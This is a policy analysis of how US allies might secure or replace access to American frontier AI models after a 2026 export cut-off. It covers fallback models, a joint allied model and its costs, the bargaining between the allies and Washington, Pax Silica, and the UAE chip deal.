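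So far Beijing seems to want a permit system rather than a ban. Six days after the proposal, an account linked to Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The state-owned Global Times reported in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. But the proposal would ban some exports outright, such as the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

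China can't disable a Chinese model that an ally has already downloaded, but it can withhold the next version. Allies could not rely on Chinese servers in an emergency either. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run short of computing power (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

An American cut-off could also slow the development of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee says that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones to build those abilities themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If Washington kept the best models from all foreigners,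 Chinese developers would have less to copy, and their models could fall further behind American ones just when allies needed a substitute.

### European and Canadian developers

Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are subject to the laws of friendly governments, which makes them easier for hospitals and ministries to trust. Cohere bought the German developer Aleph Alpha earlier in 2026 and wants partnerships with every G7 country, according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026).

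Models from allied countries are probably weaker than Chinese ones. CAISI (2026) judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, which would put it ahead of Mistral's open models. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks neither Mistral nor Cohere has come close to the frontier, and in *The Moonshot* (2026) he proposes absorbing their teams into something much larger.

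Both companies are also small. Mistral's annual recurring revenue was $400 million in January 2026, according to Sacra's *Open Models Drive Sovereign AI Spending*. In August, Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion, over 160 times as much. In June 2025, Mistral announced plans for a data centre with 18,000 Nvidia processors, and that September it raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points to Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. Washington could therefore slow Mistral's growth by restricting chip exports.

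Europe is adding computing power, but slowly. In July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. By comparison, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, much of it on AI.

A smaller developer can still be useful as a reserve. In another essay, Leicht suggests that European allies could treat a company like Mistral as a joint fallback, which might also bring it enough business to survive. A customer that already ran Mistral's model on its own machines could rely on it from the first day of a cut-off. But Mistral would probably run short of processors, as Moonshot did, if a whole country turned to it at once.

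### A jointly built frontier model

American companies control about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which proposed that middle-sized economies build frontier models together. Just after Lutnick's June order, Leicht estimated that this would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
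|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and data centres to hold them | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and local industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing allied AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht admits that his figures could be far off. For example, he budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, but paying each of them the $5 million to $8 million a year he suggests would come to less than $5 billion over four years. Delay matters more than errors of this size, which are small compared with the cost of chips. He told Reed (2026) in a June interview that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion, which would make the price about $600 billion by December.

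The project makes sense only if second-best models are nearly useless in the areas that matter most, such as defence, and if Washington can't be trusted to supply the best ones. Leicht also assumes that nobody will find a much cheaper way to build the best models. If he is wrong about any of this, allies would do better to buy American models or use Chinese ones. Brookings argues that cheap Chinese models already weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model, and that allies should concentrate on robots and industrial systems.

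Washington could stop the project by refusing to export the chips. Leicht proposes that the allies counter this by threatening to withhold ASML's machines, and South Korean memory if Seoul joins. A halt at ASML would take effect slowly, which matters less for a four-year project than for an eighteen-day cut-off, but the other problems of a tool embargo would remain. Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join, since they depend on American protection. Without them, the EU, Canada and Australia would have to pay for the project themselves and could not threaten to withhold Korean memory.

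In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj argues that allies should combine their chokepoints and demand access to American models before trying to build their own. Both plans need a coalition that Washington can't split, but bargaining costs far less than building, and a coalition that held together could still build a model later. This order is sensible, but Leicht estimates that a year of failed bargaining would add $200 billion in costs.

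Leicht doesn't expect any treasury to pay for his plan. Chan reports that in early June Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies, and that after Lutnick's order Prime Minister Mark Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Canada and the EU also signed a memorandum on AI in December 2025. These are agreements to cooperate, and nothing on the scale of Leicht's plan has followed. Even Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors and is developing models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, less than 1 per cent of the number in Leicht's plan, although its processors are a newer and faster type.

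### A bank that loses its model overnight

Most organisations would not need a national project to survive a cut-off. If Washington withdrew only one or two models, as it did in June, they could switch to another American model. An order that stopped every American developer from serving a country would be harder to deal with.

Suppose a large bank in that country uses a frontier model worth $200,000 a day to it. If it loses access, the bank falls back on Kimi K3, running on its own servers. The values and percentages below are assumptions.

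| Use | Daily value of the frontier model | Share the open model keeps | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing software | $100,000 | 70% | $30,000 |
| Documents and customer messages | $60,000 | 90% | $6,000 |
| Finding security flaws and fraud | $40,000 | 50% | $20,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | 72% | $56,000 |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If the bank stores each one in four bits, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, which fits in one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors. Suppose the bank needs four servers at its busiest times and keeps one more as a spare. Leicht's figures imply a cost of up to $100,000 per processor, including the data centre. The 40 processors would therefore cost about $4 million, or $1 million a year if they last four years. Engineers on call might add $800,000 a year, and regular tests and drills $400,000, for a total of $2.2 million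 a year.

A bank that has prepared can switch to another model in, say, two days, while an unprepared one may need two months to buy servers, rewrite its instructions for the new model and check the results. Washington may also have restricted chips, or the bank's backup may run on an American cloud service that has gone down too.

In a cut-off of two months or more, preparation would save the bank about $8.4 million. The saving stops growing after two months because an unprepared bank would also be running the open model by then. Preparation pays for itself if the chance of such a cut-off is above about 26 per cent a year. An eighteen-day cut-off would save only $2.3 million, so the bank would have to expect one almost every year to justify preparing.

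The bank can lower that threshold by using the servers every day. If the servers handled routine documents and saved the bank $1 million a year in fees to American suppliers, preparation would be worthwhile at a risk of 14 per cent. Daily use would also show staff where the open model fails. European banks should have begun some of this work already, because EU law has required them since January 2025 to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions.

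The calculation leaves out the risk of a successful attack. With the frontier model, the bank's security team may be months ahead of criminals who rely on open models, but after the cut-off both have the same tools.

### How a fallback changes the bargaining

The earlier inequality left out the sales that American companies lose in a cut-off even if the ally never retaliates. If L stands for those losses, Washington holds back when

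L + p × C + A > B

When Washington wants a concession, a good fallback lowers Washington's gain (B) because the ally can more easily refuse. The fallback also raises L, because customers who find that it works may not come back. Four days after the June order, Gordon (2026) similarly predicted in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the order could greatly increase the use of open models, including Chinese ones.

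Suppose an ally spends $10 billion a year on American AI and Washington cuts off its access for eighteen days. If the ally has no fallback, its customers return to American companies afterwards, and those companies lose about $0.5 billion in revenue. If the ally has a fallback that keeps a fifth of the business for the next two years, American companies lose $4.5 billion.

But this works only while the ally is still a large customer. If it had moved nine-tenths of its spending elsewhere, a cutoff would cost American companies only about $0.45 billion, slightly less than if the ally had no fallback. Washington might also value the alliance less, which would lower A. An ally therefore has the most influence over Washington when it could switch to other suppliers but still spends heavily on American AI.

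Preparing to leave American AI can also provoke Washington. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling countries that they could not combine membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The main target was a rival organisation led by China, but Brookings notes that the wording could also cover an allied project unconnected to China. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter. Brookings thinks Washington might also respond to a joint allied effort by placing conditions on chip exports or applying pressure through security ties.

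Chinese models are the fallback most likely to worry Washington. The House Homeland Security Committee fears that Beijing will turn cheap models into lasting dependence, which gives American officials a reason beyond lost sales to keep allies supplied. However, if an ally used Chinese models in its ministries, Washington might have a reason to withhold the most sensitive American models for fear of leaks. Using Chinese models only in an emergency, or only for routine work, would carry less risk.

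Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes this kind of hedging among four strategies for countries outside the United States and China. The bank could hedge by giving a tenth of its routine work to a local model and buying the rest from American companies. Its staff would then know how to use the fallback, and its American suppliers would still lose most of its business if Washington cut off access.

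## What allies have asked for in return for cooperation, and what they got

Allies have asked Washington for access to American AI more often than they have made threats. The EU joined an American-led supply-chain group in June 2026 and received informal reassurance about export controls, but no promise of models or chips. The United Arab Emirates offered money, electricity and strict security, and American officials promised to keep supplying it with chips. Neither has a guarantee that a determined US government could not break.

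### Why a threat needs a promise

An ally's threat works only if Washington believes it can avoid the punishment by leaving access alone, which was assumed in the earlier inequality. Let s be the chance that Europe would penalise American companies anyway, for instance to raise tax. A cut-off then raises the harm Washington should expect by only (p − s) × C. In the earlier example, two allies acting together could do harm of 16 to the United States, which stood to gain 10 from a cut-off. If Washington puts p at 80 per cent and s at zero, it expects extra harm of 12.8 and leaves access alone. If it puts s at 20 per cent, the extra harm falls to 9.6 and it cuts off access.

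Washington needs to make believable promises too. The Dutch would have more reason to copy American export controls if they could expect secure access to American AI in return. But one president's promise doesn't bind the next. Chavez notes, for example, that on his first day back in office President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order requiring AI developers to share their safety-test results. Congress can also pass a law that conflicts with what officials have promised. And the State Department usually negotiates with allies, but the Commerce Department decides on export licences.

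Even a signed agreement may not last long. In December 2025 Washington paused a technology deal it had made with Britain three months earlier, reportedly to win trade concessions. Chavez calls the general problem "permanent power, temporary restraint," because the laws that allow a cut-off stay in force while any administration can drop a promise not to use them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a rule that divided countries into three groups of buyers for advanced AI chips.

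| Group | Members | Limit on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members | No national cap |
| Middle | Most other countries, including 17 EU members, Switzerland, Israel and the UAE | About 50,000 Nvidia H100 processors or their equivalent per country up to 2027, with more for approved companies and for governments that signed a security agreement |
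| Barred | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | Almost none |

The favoured EU members were Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Poland was in the middle group, although it spent a larger share of its output on defence in 2024 than any other NATO country. The EU was about to propose AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 processors each. One of these in Poland would have needed about twice as many processors as the country's basic cap allowed.

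The European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected on the day Washington announced the rule. They said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and Virkkunen repeated this after Lutnick's order in June 2026. They did not threaten to retaliate, and the rule would have made a joint threat hard to organise. The 17 members in the middle group have only about 30 per cent of the EU's population, so they could not have won a vote under the Anti-Coercion Instrument without support from the ten favoured members, which had little reason to object.

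The Biden administration changed nothing in response. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department objected mainly to the burden on American companies, but also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Allies had made the same complaint, so their protest may have helped a little.

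European protest was probably not the main cause. It had failed for four months, and Europe was still making the same argument when the new administration announced its decision. Trump's advisers disliked the rule, which they had inherited from Biden. Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft had also lobbied against it, and Microsoft warned that countries in the middle group would turn to China. On the day of the announcement, Trump was in Saudi Arabia, starting a Gulf tour on which he wanted to sell chips to two countries whose purchases the rule would have capped.

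### The "trusted partners" talks

Lutnick's order of 12 June 2026 reached allied leaders just before the G7 summit in Evian, France. At the opening dinner, several delegates raised a possible exemption with American officials, mainly Lutnick. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that a limited number of "trusted partners" would regain access to the most advanced models. A diplomat said these could be countries or companies. The governments planned no public statement.

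The allies wanted the models for cyber defence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. At the time, no European bank could use Mythos, even though experts feared that such models would make attacks on banks much easier.

An exemption suited this dispute better than retaliation would have, because the Commerce Department could readmit vetted users in France or Japan while still keeping the models from China and Russia. The disadvantage for allies was that Washington would decide who counted as trusted and could change its mind.

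Allies no longer needed an exemption from the order after Commerce withdrew it on 30 June. In July, however, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use new frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official disputed part of this, telling CNBC that the government did not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The subject also came up at that month's NATO summit in Ankara, but Stanciuc expected the argument to remain outside the formal sessions (*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, 2026).

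By September the White House had a "trusted partner" programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that it gives companies access to the most advanced models before their public release, and that companies were unsure how it worked. Apart from the shared name, nothing published links it to the G7 idea. By early December, Washington had apparently announced no equivalent for allied governments.

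Allies have obtained access separately and at different times. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first selected partners did (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

Britain already had better access, because its AI Security Institute tests many American models before release. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. It said this was because the companies were American, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The administration dropped the request about two weeks later, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain is one of Washington's closest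 intelligence partners and helped test Fable's safeguards, yet it could still lose early access through an informal request to two companies. Washington's reasons for relenting are unclear. British diplomacy may have helped, and so may the developers, who benefit from the institute's testing.

### The EU joins Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative, begun in December 2025, to build supply chains for AI that don't depend on China, from minerals to finished chips. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan. He notes that critics call the initiative non-binding and unfocused, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Its declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, opens with a commitment to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security".

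The EU signed on 23 June 2026, while Lutnick's order still barred Europeans from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. France had blocked the decision until Washington gave informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. His main request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models, but he did not get it even informally, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026).

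The day after the ceremony, Viola warned that limits on frontier models could make Europe's technology policy more defensive, because Europeans would fear that others could switch a critical technology "on and off" from outside (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) promised better coordination and new opportunities for European business but did not mention access to models.

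France's objection seems to have achieved more than Viola's request. Washington wanted the EU in the group, so it had a reason to offer something while France held out. Viola had already come to sign when he asked for guaranteed access, and he signed without it. But the guarantee France got committed Washington to little. It covered only what membership would require, so it does not stop Congress from imposing controls on ASML through the MATCH Act.

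Washington was also signing up European governments individually. Two days after the EU's ceremony, it announced Germany and the Netherlands as new members (IANS, *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, 2026). Italy was preparing its own memorandum with Secretary of State Marco Rubio despite a quarrel between its prime minister and Trump (*Why Italy is joining the US-led Pax Silica AI initiative*, 2026). If the EU had refused to sign without guaranteed access, Washington could have continued with Germany, the Netherlands and Italy, which together supply ASML's machines and many of their components.

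In November Washington tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader pact on economic security. EU countries objected to its vague definitions, its wording on superintelligence and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The United States went ahead without them, signing the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The declaration sets up five working groups to protect sensitive technology but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (*U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

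### Washington's answer to Europe

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, has defended both the June order and allied dependence on American technology. He told Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, that the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries. At the Pax Silica summit on 25 June, while Lutnick's order was still in force, he had said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

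In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg calls it "backward and counterproductive" for every country to build its own AI. He argues that forty governments would spend billions copying last year's technology while American companies invented the next generation. He recommends that allies specialise and trade, as the United States did with 5G mobile networks. It had no major maker of 5G equipment, so it bought from trusted allies and concentrated on software and cloud services.

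Helberg is right that most countries would waste money on a frontier model of their own. But his 5G example leaves out the risk that worries Europeans. American phone companies could choose between Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung, which are based in three different countries, none of which had ever cut off American buyers. A European company that wants the best AI model has to buy it from the United States, which had cut off access that June. Helberg aims his essay at the United Nations and doesn't discuss cut-offs or offer guaranteed access. Reiners thinks the administration wants loyalty from its allies while keeping the option of using their dependence against them.

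### What the UAE offered and received

The UAE has needed American licences for advanced AI chips since 2023, because Washington feared that the chips might reach China. In May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department dropped the Diffusion Rule, the two governments agreed on an AI partnership. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt site that would follow strict American security standards. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Those involved include the Emirati developer G42 and the American companies OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025).

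The UAE also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That would average $140 billion a year, about a quarter of its 2024 economic output, so the figure is probably more of an ambition than a plan.

The UAE waited a long time for the chips. Six months after the agreement, UAE Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba welcomed Washington's permission to export them (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, 2025). In January 2026, long-term supply was still uncertain, according to the New Lines Institute (2026). The National (2026) reported that after a meeting that spring, officials called the chip agreements "ironclad" and the UAE repeated its investment promise. The ambassador confirmed the first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips in May, a year after the agreement (*The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*).

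The UAE got a public promise about future supply and then actual chips, while the EU got neither in return for joining Pax Silica. But most EU countries could already buy chips without a licence, whereas the UAE had to bargain for them.

### What "ironclad" is worth in law

An American court would be very unlikely to enforce the promise. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is a press release about "joint commitments". The Senate has not approved it as a treaty, and Congress has not made it law. The chips are exported under licences that Commerce can revoke "in whole or in part, without notice", as Chavez points out. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the rules companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court.

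The promise also covers only chips, and it applies only while the UAE keeps to its security terms. Two months after officials called it ironclad, Lutnick barred all foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no exception for the UAE.

Still, Chavez argues that Washington would lose more by backing out of a promise it had made publicly and repeatedly. Other governments would notice if it broke its word to a country that had kept its own. This raises A in the earlier inequality, which is what Washington loses by damaging a relationship even if the ally does nothing in return.

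The UAE has some protection against a cutoff because Washington can't easily take back chips already in Abu Dhabi, although American companies at the site would have to stop operating them if ordered to. The UAE can also slow its future investment. The money it has already invested in the United States gives it much less influence, because Washington could freeze those assets in an emergency.

### Proposals for a binding guarantee

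Chavez wants Washington to limit its own power to cut off allies that meet agreed security standards. It could cut off an ally only for specified reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users or stealing model weights. It would normally have to name the legal power it was using, warn the ally and give it time to fix the problem. Hospitals and other essential services would stay connected even during a full cut-off. If Washington objected to a model rather than to a country, it would have to justify how broad the restriction was and choose the narrowest one that worked.

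These rules would have made the June order harder to issue. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and restricted every foreigner because of a flaw no ally had caused. But Chavez also allows a faster procedure for emergencies, and a government that wanted to get around the rules could declare an emergency. Someone would then have to decide within days whether it was real, and American courts usually defer to the president on national security.

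Chavez would begin with the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to packages of American technology, and later put the rules into law. A law would be harder to undo than a promise by officials, but it might still not be enough. In 1978 Congress passed an act that promised reliable nuclear fuel to countries with sound policies against the spread of weapons, and the same act led to a halt in exports to Europe weeks later.

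His most encouraging precedent is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and in 2007 it decided to build its next satellites without the ability to do so. A later president could not reverse that with an order, because those satellites would lack the equipment. The closest equivalent for AI would be a copy of the model running on the ally's own machines, but developers and American security officials would be reluctant to allow that.

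In an essay written before the June order, Leicht advised countries other than the United States and China to become indispensable suppliers of something AI makes more valuable, such as factories, robots or industrial data, and to trade it for guaranteed access to models and chips. Germany or Japan, for example, could offer industrial capacity that the United States needs to compete with China. He wants countries to negotiate early because he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important.

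The main danger is that Washington takes what the ally offers and then breaks its promise, as Britain discovered when it gave up its uranium in 1948. The ally should therefore deliver in instalments. Suppose its cooperation is worth 20 to Washington, which could gain 10 by cutting off the ally's access, and no other losses matter. If the ally delivers everything at once, Washington can then cut it off without losing any of that cooperation. If it delivers 2 a year for ten years, Washington would still lose 12 by breaking the deal after the fourth year, but only 8 after the sixth, which is less than it would gain. The agreement would stop protecting the ally about halfway through, so the two sides would have to renew it before then.

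Stopping instalments of cooperation is still retaliation. If the ally is supplying something it needs to sell anyway, such as ASML's machines, stopping sales causes it the same losses as an embargo. New cooperation that costs the ally money, such as subsidised data centres or stricter controls on China, is easier to withdraw.

**Computing sites.** An ally could also offer American developers the electricity and land they need for data centres that serve customers elsewhere. If Washington broke the agreement, the ally could cut the power. This would take effect within minutes, while a halt to ASML's deliveries would take a year. The harm would depend on how much computing the site did and how quickly the developer could move the work. Cutting the power would also scare off other investors and might disconnect the ally's own users. An American company would be unlikely to put its most important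 work in a country that threatened to do this, so the UAE's five-gigawatt site may give it less influence than its size suggests.

**Contracts with developers.** A customer can negotiate for warning of changes, help switching suppliers and compensation if the service stops. Chavez wants every company in an officially supported export package to offer such protections, including encryption keys that only the customer holds. They would help most if a developer changed its policy without an order from Washington, as Chavez notes SpaceX did when it limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellites.

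A contract can't keep a model running once Washington has forbidden it, but it could make the order more expensive for American companies. In the earlier example of an ally that spends $10 billion a year on American AI, an eighteen-day cut-off cost these companies about $0.5 billion. If their contracts promised a refund of three months' fees, they would owe another $2.5 billion and have a much stronger reason to lobby against the order. Developers usually exclude liability for government orders, so customers would have to pay for this promise, and only a very large buyer or a group of governments could insist on it.

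### Whether cooperation works better than threats

ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* argues for cooperation, supports the EU's decision to join Pax Silica, and warns that excluding American cloud providers would deprive Europe of the best tools for defence and cybersecurity. Reiners thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger of losing access, since Washington can coerce allies in ways that would hurt American companies less. But he wants Washington to guarantee access, because European fears could drive customers to Chinese models. Leicht doesn't expect great powers to be generous and thinks allies will get only what they can trade for.

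| Ally | What it offered | What it received | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Membership of Pax Silica | Informal comfort on chip export controls | Any promise of chips or models |
| UAE | Investment, a large computing site and security terms | Chips and a public promise of more | A promise it could enforce, or any promise of models |
| Taiwan | $250 billion of investment | Lower tariffs | A public guarantee of frontier models |
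| Britain | Help with testing models | Early access for its testers, restored in October | Protection against another request to withhold models |

Cooperation has benefited some allies. The UAE has chips it could not otherwise have bought, and no ally has gained a comparable supply by threatening Washington. But the UAE was paying over time and could still stop, and France won its concession while refusing to let the EU sign. Both still had something to withhold, though neither is known to have threatened retaliation. Britain is the best example of an ally that regained access without visible pressure, though its talks with Washington were private.

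None of this helped in June, when Lutnick barred British, Japanese and Emirati users along with everyone else. An ally that wants protection against an order like that has to ask for it before giving Washington what it wants. The EU has another chance to do so because it has not signed the San Francisco Declaration, and it could make guaranteed access a condition of signing. But Washington has already gone ahead with nine other countries, so it may not value the EU's signature enough to agree.
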